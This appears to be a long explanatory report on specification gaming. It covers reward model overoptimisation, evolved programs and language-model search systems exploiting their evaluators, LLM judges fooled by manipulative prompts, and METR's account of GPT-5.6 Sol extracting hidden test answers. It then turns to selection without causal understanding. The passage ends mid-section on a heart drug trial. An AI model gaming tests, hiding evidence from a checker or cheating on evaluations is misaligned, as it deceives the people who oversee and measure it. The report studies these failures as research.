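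Peter Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, but some creatures did well simply by being tall towers that never moved. He replaced this with a score that gave a motionless tower nothing. Some creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as earlier ones, but when Krcah watched them move, he saw that they were poles toppling over.

The sorting program came from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by selection. An empty list passes the test because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate full marks. The jammed barometers spread through copying, but the other candidates here got full marks without inheriting anything, because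 they shared the evaluator that one candidate had broken.

Robert Feldt, who ran the aircraft experiment, expected it to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious of the simulator. A computer stores each number in a limited space, and a number too large for that space can end up stored as zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the pilot when a real pilot would have felt an enormous one.

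Repairing the evaluator may only change which exploit evolves. To stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, Charles Ofria measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, so mutants survived if they stopped replicating when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms that spread were ones that performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. The organisms needed no awareness of the test, because the procedure selected for any mutation that made them replicate more slowly inside it than outside. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in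 the real environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising. The collection therefore shows that such failures occur in many kinds of systems, but not how often.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

To see how a goal changes as search gets stronger, researchers have to measure it repeatedly, which is expensive when the goal is human approval. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing human judges with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treating its score as the goal. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers then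 optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they went.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original model did, and grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed two curves, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

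R = d(α − βd) and R = d(α − β ln d).

The original model has a score of zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the goal rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The next table applies the best-of-n formula with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

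| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is worse than the highest-scoring of ten, but still better than a random answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no good formula for the proxy's own score.

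Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both language models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same, but the experiment covered only two sizes.

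Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but reached a higher peak. Many developers add a penalty for divergence to the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

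If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall, as in the archery club. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This is plausible, but the curves alone cannot establish it, since noise with heavy enough tails could also make the gold score fall.

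The main limitation is the synthetic goal. The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, and the experiment measures how the proxies diverge from the gold model, but not how the gold model's labels diverge from what people want. For example, people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be right. The proxies and the gold model also shared a design, so they may have made similar mistakes, and a proxy might diverge from people sooner than it did from the gold model. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may break down for models that can.

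Later work has extended the curves without removing this limitation. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the goal, although a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law that accounts for the amount of preference data. In tests where the score of a 70-billion-parameter gold model again served as the goal, and the proxies were based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

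Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They consider the strong regime plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The experiments with gold models partly support them, since the fitted curves fall without limit if extended far enough. But the decline was smooth, and Gao and colleagues predicted it well beyond their first data because they could check the gold score whenever they wanted. A developer who can measure the goal occasionally may be able to estimate where the peak lies, but can't do so from the proxy alone, because it keeps rising.

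### Language models in program search

In several recent systems, a language model generates the variants to select from. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the model modifies some of the best programs so far, and a fixed evaluator runs and scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It reports new results, but also a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system used loopholes in the set-up.

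It occurred in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions whose scores were impossibly high.

For a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates a function's average by checking it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimate of 1, though its true average is 0. An evaluator that checks a condition such as "positive everywhere" at only some points has the same weakness. The proven limit made the false scores in the integral problem easy to recognise, but in a problem with no known limit, the same error might be mistaken for a discovery.

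For closely related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only bounded step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. With such a function, nothing can go undetected between the points the evaluator checks. The search then improved on previous results, in one case lowering an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. They write that they would use the same restriction if they tried the first problem again.

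The next table gives some other improvements.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Volume of a rigid object that can pass two turns in a three-dimensional corridor | About 1.77 | At least 1.81 |

We can trust these results more than a high score alone because each is a definite object that other people can check without the evaluator. Rounding errors left tiny overlaps between the spheres, so the researchers used a mathematical result to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For a harder version of that problem,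 the automatic translation failed, and the researchers checked the proof by hand.

AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result in most of the 67 problems, and in some it fell short. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at finding results that existing methods could reach, but only with a lot of human time. Expert advice also helped the search. For the grid problem, the researchers told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge.

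An evaluator can also score correctly but test too few kinds of cases. One problem was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. AlphaEvolve was asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but when Georgiev and colleagues tested one of them on other values of n, its results were inconsistent.

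According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, the system cannot modify the evaluator. This prevents tricks like deleting the answer files, but the evaluator can still be incomplete. The experts in the study usually began with a clear mathematical aim, then spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and better ways to score results.

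The boundary is weaker in some other systems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that improves itself by rewriting its code. The researchers asked it to reduce a fault in which the underlying language model writes as if it had used a tool, such as a test program, when it had not. Genuine tool use left special markers in the logs, and the evaluator looked for places where the model had imitated them in its ordinary text. One version of the program replaced the text markers with a different format, so the evaluator had nothing to find and gave it a high score, but the model still made false claims. Such cases were more frequent when the program could see the checking functions. Another version partly reduced the fault without any trick, so real improvement was possible.

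*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits in a search for a better way to manage a language model's memory. The evolved programs had to decide which parts of an earlier text to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator did not check that the selection fitted the budget, so a program that did no selecting could score well. The second exploit relied on the same missing check, but also changed code that was supposed to be off limits, a restriction the instructions to the language model had never mentioned. The researchers discarded the program with the exploit and reported an earlier one instead. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single run whether the earlier program was a reliable improvement or the product of a lucky line of descent.

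One exploit can affect the whole search if the system keeps choosing it as a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the exploit's descendants may take over the population and make the remaining rounds almost useless. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read each program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents.

### Real scores that mean less than they seem

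Even without an exploit, a high score can misrepresent what the search has achieved. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four program-search systems on 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests, which use public tests during development and private tests for final judging. The researchers took each program that had set a new best public score and scored it again on the private tests.

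Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their public scores improved while their private results got worse. On one problem, one system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The study covers 30 combinations of run and problem, which is too few to rank the systems but enough to show that public and private scores can move in opposite directions.

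Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress on the mathematical tasks came from new ideas. They took programs from the middle of the runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 calls to the evaluator per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this tuning matched or beat the best score from the full 100-round run. The scores were real, so the search did not fail if the goal was just a better solution. But it would usually be wrong to infer from the final score that the search had kept inventing better algorithms in the later rounds.

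### When the evaluator is a language model

Some tasks have no simple test, so researchers use a language model as the judge. Georgiev and colleagues did this in a logic puzzle in which a player questions three guards, who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and then opens one of three doors for a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve wrote the player's program, cheap language models acted as the guards, and the score was the average winnings over 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

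Within minutes, the search found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110, but it scored only $83 because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs tried to manipulate the guards, and the winning one reached $110 by falsely telling them that their roles no longer applied. The evaluator therefore underrated a correct solution and gave full marks to one that broke the rules of the puzzle.

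A similar failure occurred in a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Developers use such searches to find weaknesses before other people do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Samvelyan and colleagues scored each prompt by a reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that produced unsafe answers, but also prompts that made the reward model classify safe answers as unsafe. A judge that compared answers with one another was more resistant to this error.

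Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. In *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, and the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a style check stopped this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from examples. If the evaluator checks only whether each example gets the right label, an answer can pass by listing the examples without stating any rule.

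A flaw in a judge affects the result only if the search produces candidates that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which flaws a language model learns to exploit when a judge's verdict is its only reward. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers fitted any of 14 known patterns of exploitation. In control runs starting from this rate, no exploitation took hold within 300 training steps. The researchers therefore seeded other runs with such patterns. In those runs, the model first adopted the patterns that were more common at the start.

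Their explanation is that a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded answers. If so, a pattern rewarded once per hundred answers should take hold ten times sooner than one rewarded once per thousand. They also expected hard questions to make exploitation more likely. The training method scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above the average for answers to the same question. A successful answer scores 1 if half of eight answers succeed, but 2.6 if it is the only one that does. On a hard question, the only successful answer may well be an exploit.

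The control runs offer some reassurance that a flawed judge does not always spoil short training. They are weaker evidence about long training, because at a rate of one answer in 9,200, a run that generated a million answers would contain more than 100 that fit a pattern, even if training did not change the rate.

### How much a score depends on the treatment of cheating

When a system sometimes exploits its tests, evaluators have to decide how to count those attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide this in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

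METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

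| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of a certain length, solves 6 within the rules, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (6 out of 12) if those attempts are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so this length is above the horizon by the first method, below it by the second and equal to it by the third.

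METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how much acceptable work the model will deliver, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. It also depends on METR detecting every case, since undetected cheating counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts instead biases the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

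METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

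The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A buyer who accepted the 270-hour figure would conclude from the same attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of Opus 4.6.

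## How far can selection get without causal understanding?

AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluator in one problem, but in several others it beat the best known results. Selection often improves what people want improved, even when nobody could have worked out the answer in advance. Human technology may be the largest example. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, depend for food on hunting bows, whose design involves several mechanical trade-offs. In interviews, skilled Hadza bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. If each generation copied the bows that shot best, good designs could have built up without anyone knowing why they worked.

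### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a laboratory test of this idea, conducted in Lille. Participants adjusted a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. They could put one weight at any of 12 positions on each spoke, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to turn. Weights further out at the top and on the right shift the centre of mass so that gravity gives the wheel a better start, but they also make it harder to turn. One very good design keeps every weight near the axle except the top one.

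French students took part in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and learned the wheel's speed after every one. Everyone except the first in a chain also saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each participant predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First in the chain | Fifth in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
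| Average test score (out of 10) | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Run times fell from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel reaches about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible gain while their test scores stayed the same.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of the wheel. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Many of the theories covered only one of the two properties, and people who inherited such a theory understood that property better and the other worse.

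The participants chose which wheels to try, so the search was not entirely blind. From the start, they tended to put the centre of mass in the useful part of the wheel. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random". The experiment suggests that a device can improve without any improvement in understanding, but it doesn't show what people with no understanding at all would have achieved.

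### Did the participants understand more than the test showed?

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that both the wheels and people's understanding improved along the chains. Their informal account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains why they doubted the first test. For each pair of wheels, participants could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. People who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it a third of the time. The Lyon team removed this option, wrote longer tests and added a control group that never used the wheel.

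The objection is fair, but it probably can't explain the whole difference. If people gave the useless answer a third of the time whatever they knew, every score would be a third lower, and a real improvement would look a third smaller but wouldn't disappear. The uncertainty of the original result is a more serious weakness. The estimated change in the test score was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a gain of one point over the four steps from the first person to the fifth.

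Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Every participant wrote a theory for the next person, and the researchers graded the theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the test of paired wheels were correlated with neither. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

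This is a good criticism of the test, but the grades have problems too. Participants read their predecessor's theory before writing their own, so a theory could improve through copying and small corrections, just as a wheel could. Speed and theory quality both rise along a chain, which would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. The grades also depend on effort. They fell in the fifth generation, whose members knew nobody would read their theories.

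Derex and Boyd wrote *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* in reply to an earlier article by two of the Lyon researchers. In it, Derex and Boyd deny having claimed that reasoning plays no role. They had claimed that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. The replications don't refute this, since understanding could rise in Lyon without being the reason the wheels got faster. But a flat score on a disputed test is limited support for their claim.

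In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) later used the same wheel to study the theories themselves. They gave 160 people a theory before they started and gave another 40 people none. After five attempts, 45% of the people given the correct theory, which covers both properties, could state it, compared with none of the 40 who had no theory. But 30% of those given a misleading theory repeated it at the end, although nobody in the group without a theory came up with it. Participants in every group tried about the same number of different wheels, but they mostly tried wheels that fitted their theory. A bad theory can therefore survive even when bad wheels are dropped for being measurably slow, because people who believe the theory rarely build the wheels that would show it is wrong.

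Copying without understanding may even be the best policy for most people. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, which reports a tournament between learning strategies, notes that individuals struggle to improve technology that is already highly refined. For example, someone who tries to invent a new type of car will almost certainly make one that is worse than the cars already on sale.

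### Directed evolution of enzymes

Chemists have deliberately applied selection to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. An enzyme is a chain of hundreds of building blocks, and it is very hard to predict how changing one will affect what the enzyme does. In directed evolution, chemists introduce random mutations into an enzyme's gene, let bacteria produce the variants, measure how well each works, and repeat the process with the best one.

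Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold published one of the first successes in 1993. They worked with subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down proteins in water but works badly in dimethylformamide, an industrial solvent. They grew bacteria with mutated versions of the enzyme's gene on plates that contained milk protein and some of the solvent. An enzyme that still worked cleared a ring around its colony, so they could pick out good variants by eye. After several rounds, their best variant was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme at splitting a test molecule in 60% dimethylformamide. Arnold later received half of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for her work on directed evolution.

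People in this field have a saying, "you get what you screen for". Chemists often test thousands of variants, so they use a substitute molecule that changes colour when an enzyme splits it. After a few rounds, they may have an enzyme that is excellent at splitting the substitute but no better at the reaction they need. Similarly, an enzyme selected at room temperature may stop working in a hot factory tank. Chen and Arnold's milk protein was also a proxy, but they tested the enzymes in the solvent where they wanted them to work, and the improvement carried over to a different molecule.

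### What the successes have in common

In all the successful cases, the score is close to the goal, people try the variants in the real setting, and later use resembles the test. The table shows whether these three conditions hold in those cases and in four from earlier in the report.

| Case | Is the score close to the goal? | Is the setting real? | Does later use resemble the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
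| Wheels | Yes, speed is the goal | Yes | Yes, the same track |
| Subtilisin E | Fairly close | Yes, the solvent itself | Yes, in that solvent |
| Hens selected by family | Fairly close | Yes, shared cages | Yes |
| Hens selected in single cages | Fairly close for a hen kept alone | No, if farms use shared cages | No |
| Aircraft brakes | Yes, as long as the numbers are right | No, a faulty simulator | No |
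| AlphaEvolve's tilings | Yes, the number of tiles | Yes | No, the tests covered only perfect squares |

When all three conditions hold, the person selecting doesn't need to know why the score correlates with the goal, because nothing happens that could break the correlation. If wheels with a heavy top are fast on this track today, they will be fast on it tomorrow. The simulated dog that learned on-policy had a similar advantage.

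Selection can succeed even when the score contains random error. In the benign regime, for example, the goal keeps rising even though much of the top scorers' lead comes from luck.

The conditions summarise a handful of cases and are not a theorem. The first is the hardest to check when nobody can measure the goal. For example, a breeder may not know exactly how egg records relate to profit, but she knows whether her hens will be housed alone.

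### Far from the limit of what is possible

A proxy that omits something important may still be safe for a while. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth argues that the danger depends on how much people have already optimised. In his example, a nail factory can make more nails by buying machines or by using smaller moulds. Adding machines affects the output's value only by changing the number of nails, so the count is a good guide for choosing machines. The choice of mould also affects the nails' size, which the count ignores.

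But even for moulds, Wentworth expects little harm at first. A randomly designed mould is as likely to be too big as too small. If it makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both the number of nails and their size. Real factories are different because somebody has already made the easy improvements. Wentworth thinks most are near a Pareto optimum, where nobody can improve one thing, such as the number of nails, without making another worse.

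A reader of the essay proposed a simple example with two quantities, x and y. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and we can use a version in which the only restriction is x² + y² ≤ 2, so every possible state lies inside a circle or on its edge. Someone who increases x without caring about y might follow this path:

| Stage | x | y | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, well inside the circle | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
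| Reaches the edge | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Moves along the edge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The goal rises until x is 1 and then falls almost to where it began. The second step resembles a factory of perfectionists, which Wentworth says can still benefit from making more nails, even if quality drops. Neth's conditions concern the last row, and Wentworth's argument helps explain the steps leading up to it.

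The example also shows why people would trust such a proxy. Among states picked at random from the whole circle, x and the goal have a correlation of 0.71. On the part of the edge where x and y are both positive, the correlation is only about 0.2. Someone who chose the proxy by studying ordinary states would be relying on a relationship that is much weaker among the best ones.

The argument depends on which changes are available. If the effects of a change on x and on y are unrelated, choosing the change that raises x most doesn't change y on average, as Wentworth expects. But suppose one mutation raises x by 1 and doesn't affect y, while another raises x by 2 and lowers y by 3. Selection on x will favor the second, and the goal will fall by 1 even if the population is far from any limit. The fierce gene in laying hens is an example, since it reduces the cage's output as soon as one hen carries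 it.

A proxy is often safer far from the limit, but errors in the evaluator can cause harm there too. The program that evolved aircraft brakes exploited an error in its simulator long before it could have run out of legitimate ways to stop a plane.

Raising the proxy from a Pareto optimum must, by definition, harm at least one other objective. Wentworth's claim that it will definitely harm all of them is slightly too strong. For example, a factory might make its nails smaller but stronger and produce more of them, which harms only size.

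His claim that most real systems are near a Pareto optimum is also uncertain. He argues that everyone quickly agrees to an improvement that obviously has no drawbacks, but some improvements aren't obvious. Derex and colleagues describe early aircraft turbines whose blades were fixed to a disc too close to the hot part of the blade. The disc overheated, so engineers had to make it from a heavy, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost ten years to arrive at the solution, which was to increase the distance between the disc and the hot part of the blade.

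### When good performance requires a causal model

An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. If conditions change, an agent that has learned only correlations may fail. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs well under enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

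They measure performance by regret, as in the casino simulations, but compare the agent with the best possible policy. The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions occurs with a given probability. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.

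The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, an agent might decide whether the family from the barometer example should have a picnic. A picnic is worth 1 on a dry day and −1 on a wet day, and staying at home is worth 0, so the best policy is to have a picnic whenever the chance of a dry day is above 50%. The agent can't see the sky or the barometer, but an experimenter tells it what she is about to do.

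Suppose she sets the air pressure to high, and the agent chooses a picnic. She then announces that she will also force rain on a fraction q of days, and slowly increases q. The agent switches to staying at home when q reaches 37.5%, so the chance of a dry day at that point must be 50%. If p is the chance of a dry day under high pressure, then (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.8. The experimenter has learned this probability from the agent's choices alone. She repeats the procedure for other settings, and forces dry days instead of wet ones when the agent begins by staying at home.

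| What the experimenter sets | Where the agent switches | Inferred chance of a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure high | 37.5% of days forced wet | 80% |
| Pressure low | 16.7% of days forced dry | 40% |
| Needle at "Fair" | 16.7% of days forced wet | 60% |
| Needle at "Rain" | 16.7% of days forced wet | 60% |

Changing the air pressure changes the chance of a dry day, but moving the barometer needle doesn't. We can therefore infer from the agent's choices that the causal diagram has an arrow from pressure to weather and none from needle to weather. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, knowing the best policy under every mixture of local interventions is enough to work out the whole causal diagram, with its probabilities, for the variables that affect the reward.

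An agent with some regret reveals less. If it can lose up to 0.02 per decision, it might switch when the chance of a dry day is anywhere between 49% and 51%, so the experimenter could only place p between about 0.78 and 0.82. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small, and the experimenter may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

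The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the agent's decision must not affect the variables on which its reward depends. A picnic doesn't change the weather, but a farmer's choice of feed changes the health of her cows, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption. Second, the best decision must depend on the state of the environment. If the family enjoyed picnics equally in any weather, its choices would reveal nothing about rain.

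The phrase "must have learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policy. The agent need not store a diagram or reason about causes in any familiar way. A long list of the best responses to every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem, although we wouldn't normally call such a list understanding.

The theorem does not imply this for an environment that never changes. A family that always consults the same barometer in the same house can plan its picnics well without knowing whether the needle controls the weather. People likewise tested most of this section's successes, from the wheel to the enzyme, in one setting and used them in much the same one, so they did not need to predict what would happen in another.

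### Many goals in one environment

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (2025), applies even when the environment's rules stay fixed. It covers agents whose actions change the state of the environment, which the earlier theorem excluded. If such an agent can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, one can estimate the probability of each outcome of each action from its behaviour. This is less than a full causal diagram because it doesn't show which parts of the environment affect which others, only the effects of the agent's own actions.

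The same work shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without learning these probabilities. The paper also distinguishes its result from older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, in which a rational agent behaves as if it had beliefs about the world. One can invent beliefs and aims that fit an agent choosing at random, but this doesn't mean the agent needed those beliefs to choose.

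The 2025 proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that agents with a narrower range of abilities must also contain a model. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is a similar study of decisions under uncertainty.

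### Can selection produce causal understanding?

Natural selection has no causal understanding, but it has produced animals that reason about causes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes human causal thinking as an adaptation to a complex, changing environment that contains other people. People's causal models are often incomplete, but good enough to guide what they do.

Training a machine on a score can have a similar result. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that could not have occurred in training. This is evidence of something like a causal model, although Othello has simple rules and no hidden variables.

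The theorems suggest when to expect such a result. If selection finds an agent that does well under many interventions or at many goals, that agent contains a model. But the theorems don't guarantee that selection will find such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make it possible to learn one from the available data. Ten years of records can show how often a high needle precedes a dry day, but without further assumptions they can't show what would happen if somebody moved the needle.

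The tests also have to include the right changes often enough. Suppose one strategy follows the needle and another follows the air pressure. The needle normally shows the pressure exactly. With the probabilities in the table above, and high and low pressure equally common, both strategies make the right choice on 70% of ordinary days. If nobody ever touches the needle, their results give no basis for selecting one over the other. If somebody sets the needle at random on one day in ten, the strategy that follows it is right on only 68% of days. Detecting this difference reliably would require testing each strategy separately for about 4,300 days, or nearly 12 years. More frequent interference would make the difference detectable much sooner.

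Even when selection produces a causal model, the person running the selection may not gain one. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to one study, has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. They hope people will be able to extract causal models from capable agents. The experimenter's questions about picnics do this in principle. So far, Richens and Everitt have tested the method in simulated environments with two hidden variables, but a realistic environment would require vastly more questions.

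Having a causal model also doesn't make an agent pursue the goal that its score is meant to measure. The theorems take the agent's reward as given, and a good model of the environment helps an agent increase any quantity that depends on the environment. A program that understood how its evaluator worked could use that knowledge to do the task better or to find the files that contain the answers.

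## How can a failing metric be detected, and what limits the damage?

Anyone who runs a selection process needs a way to check that the goal still improves as the score rises. Medical researchers have long experience of this problem because they often choose between candidate drugs using a proxy, which they call a surrogate endpoint. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, while blood pressure or tumour size can change within weeks. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes the goal as how a patient "feels, functions or survives".

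### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year received the drugs, according to Fleming and Powers.

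Twenty-seven hospitals and clinics began to test this belief in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

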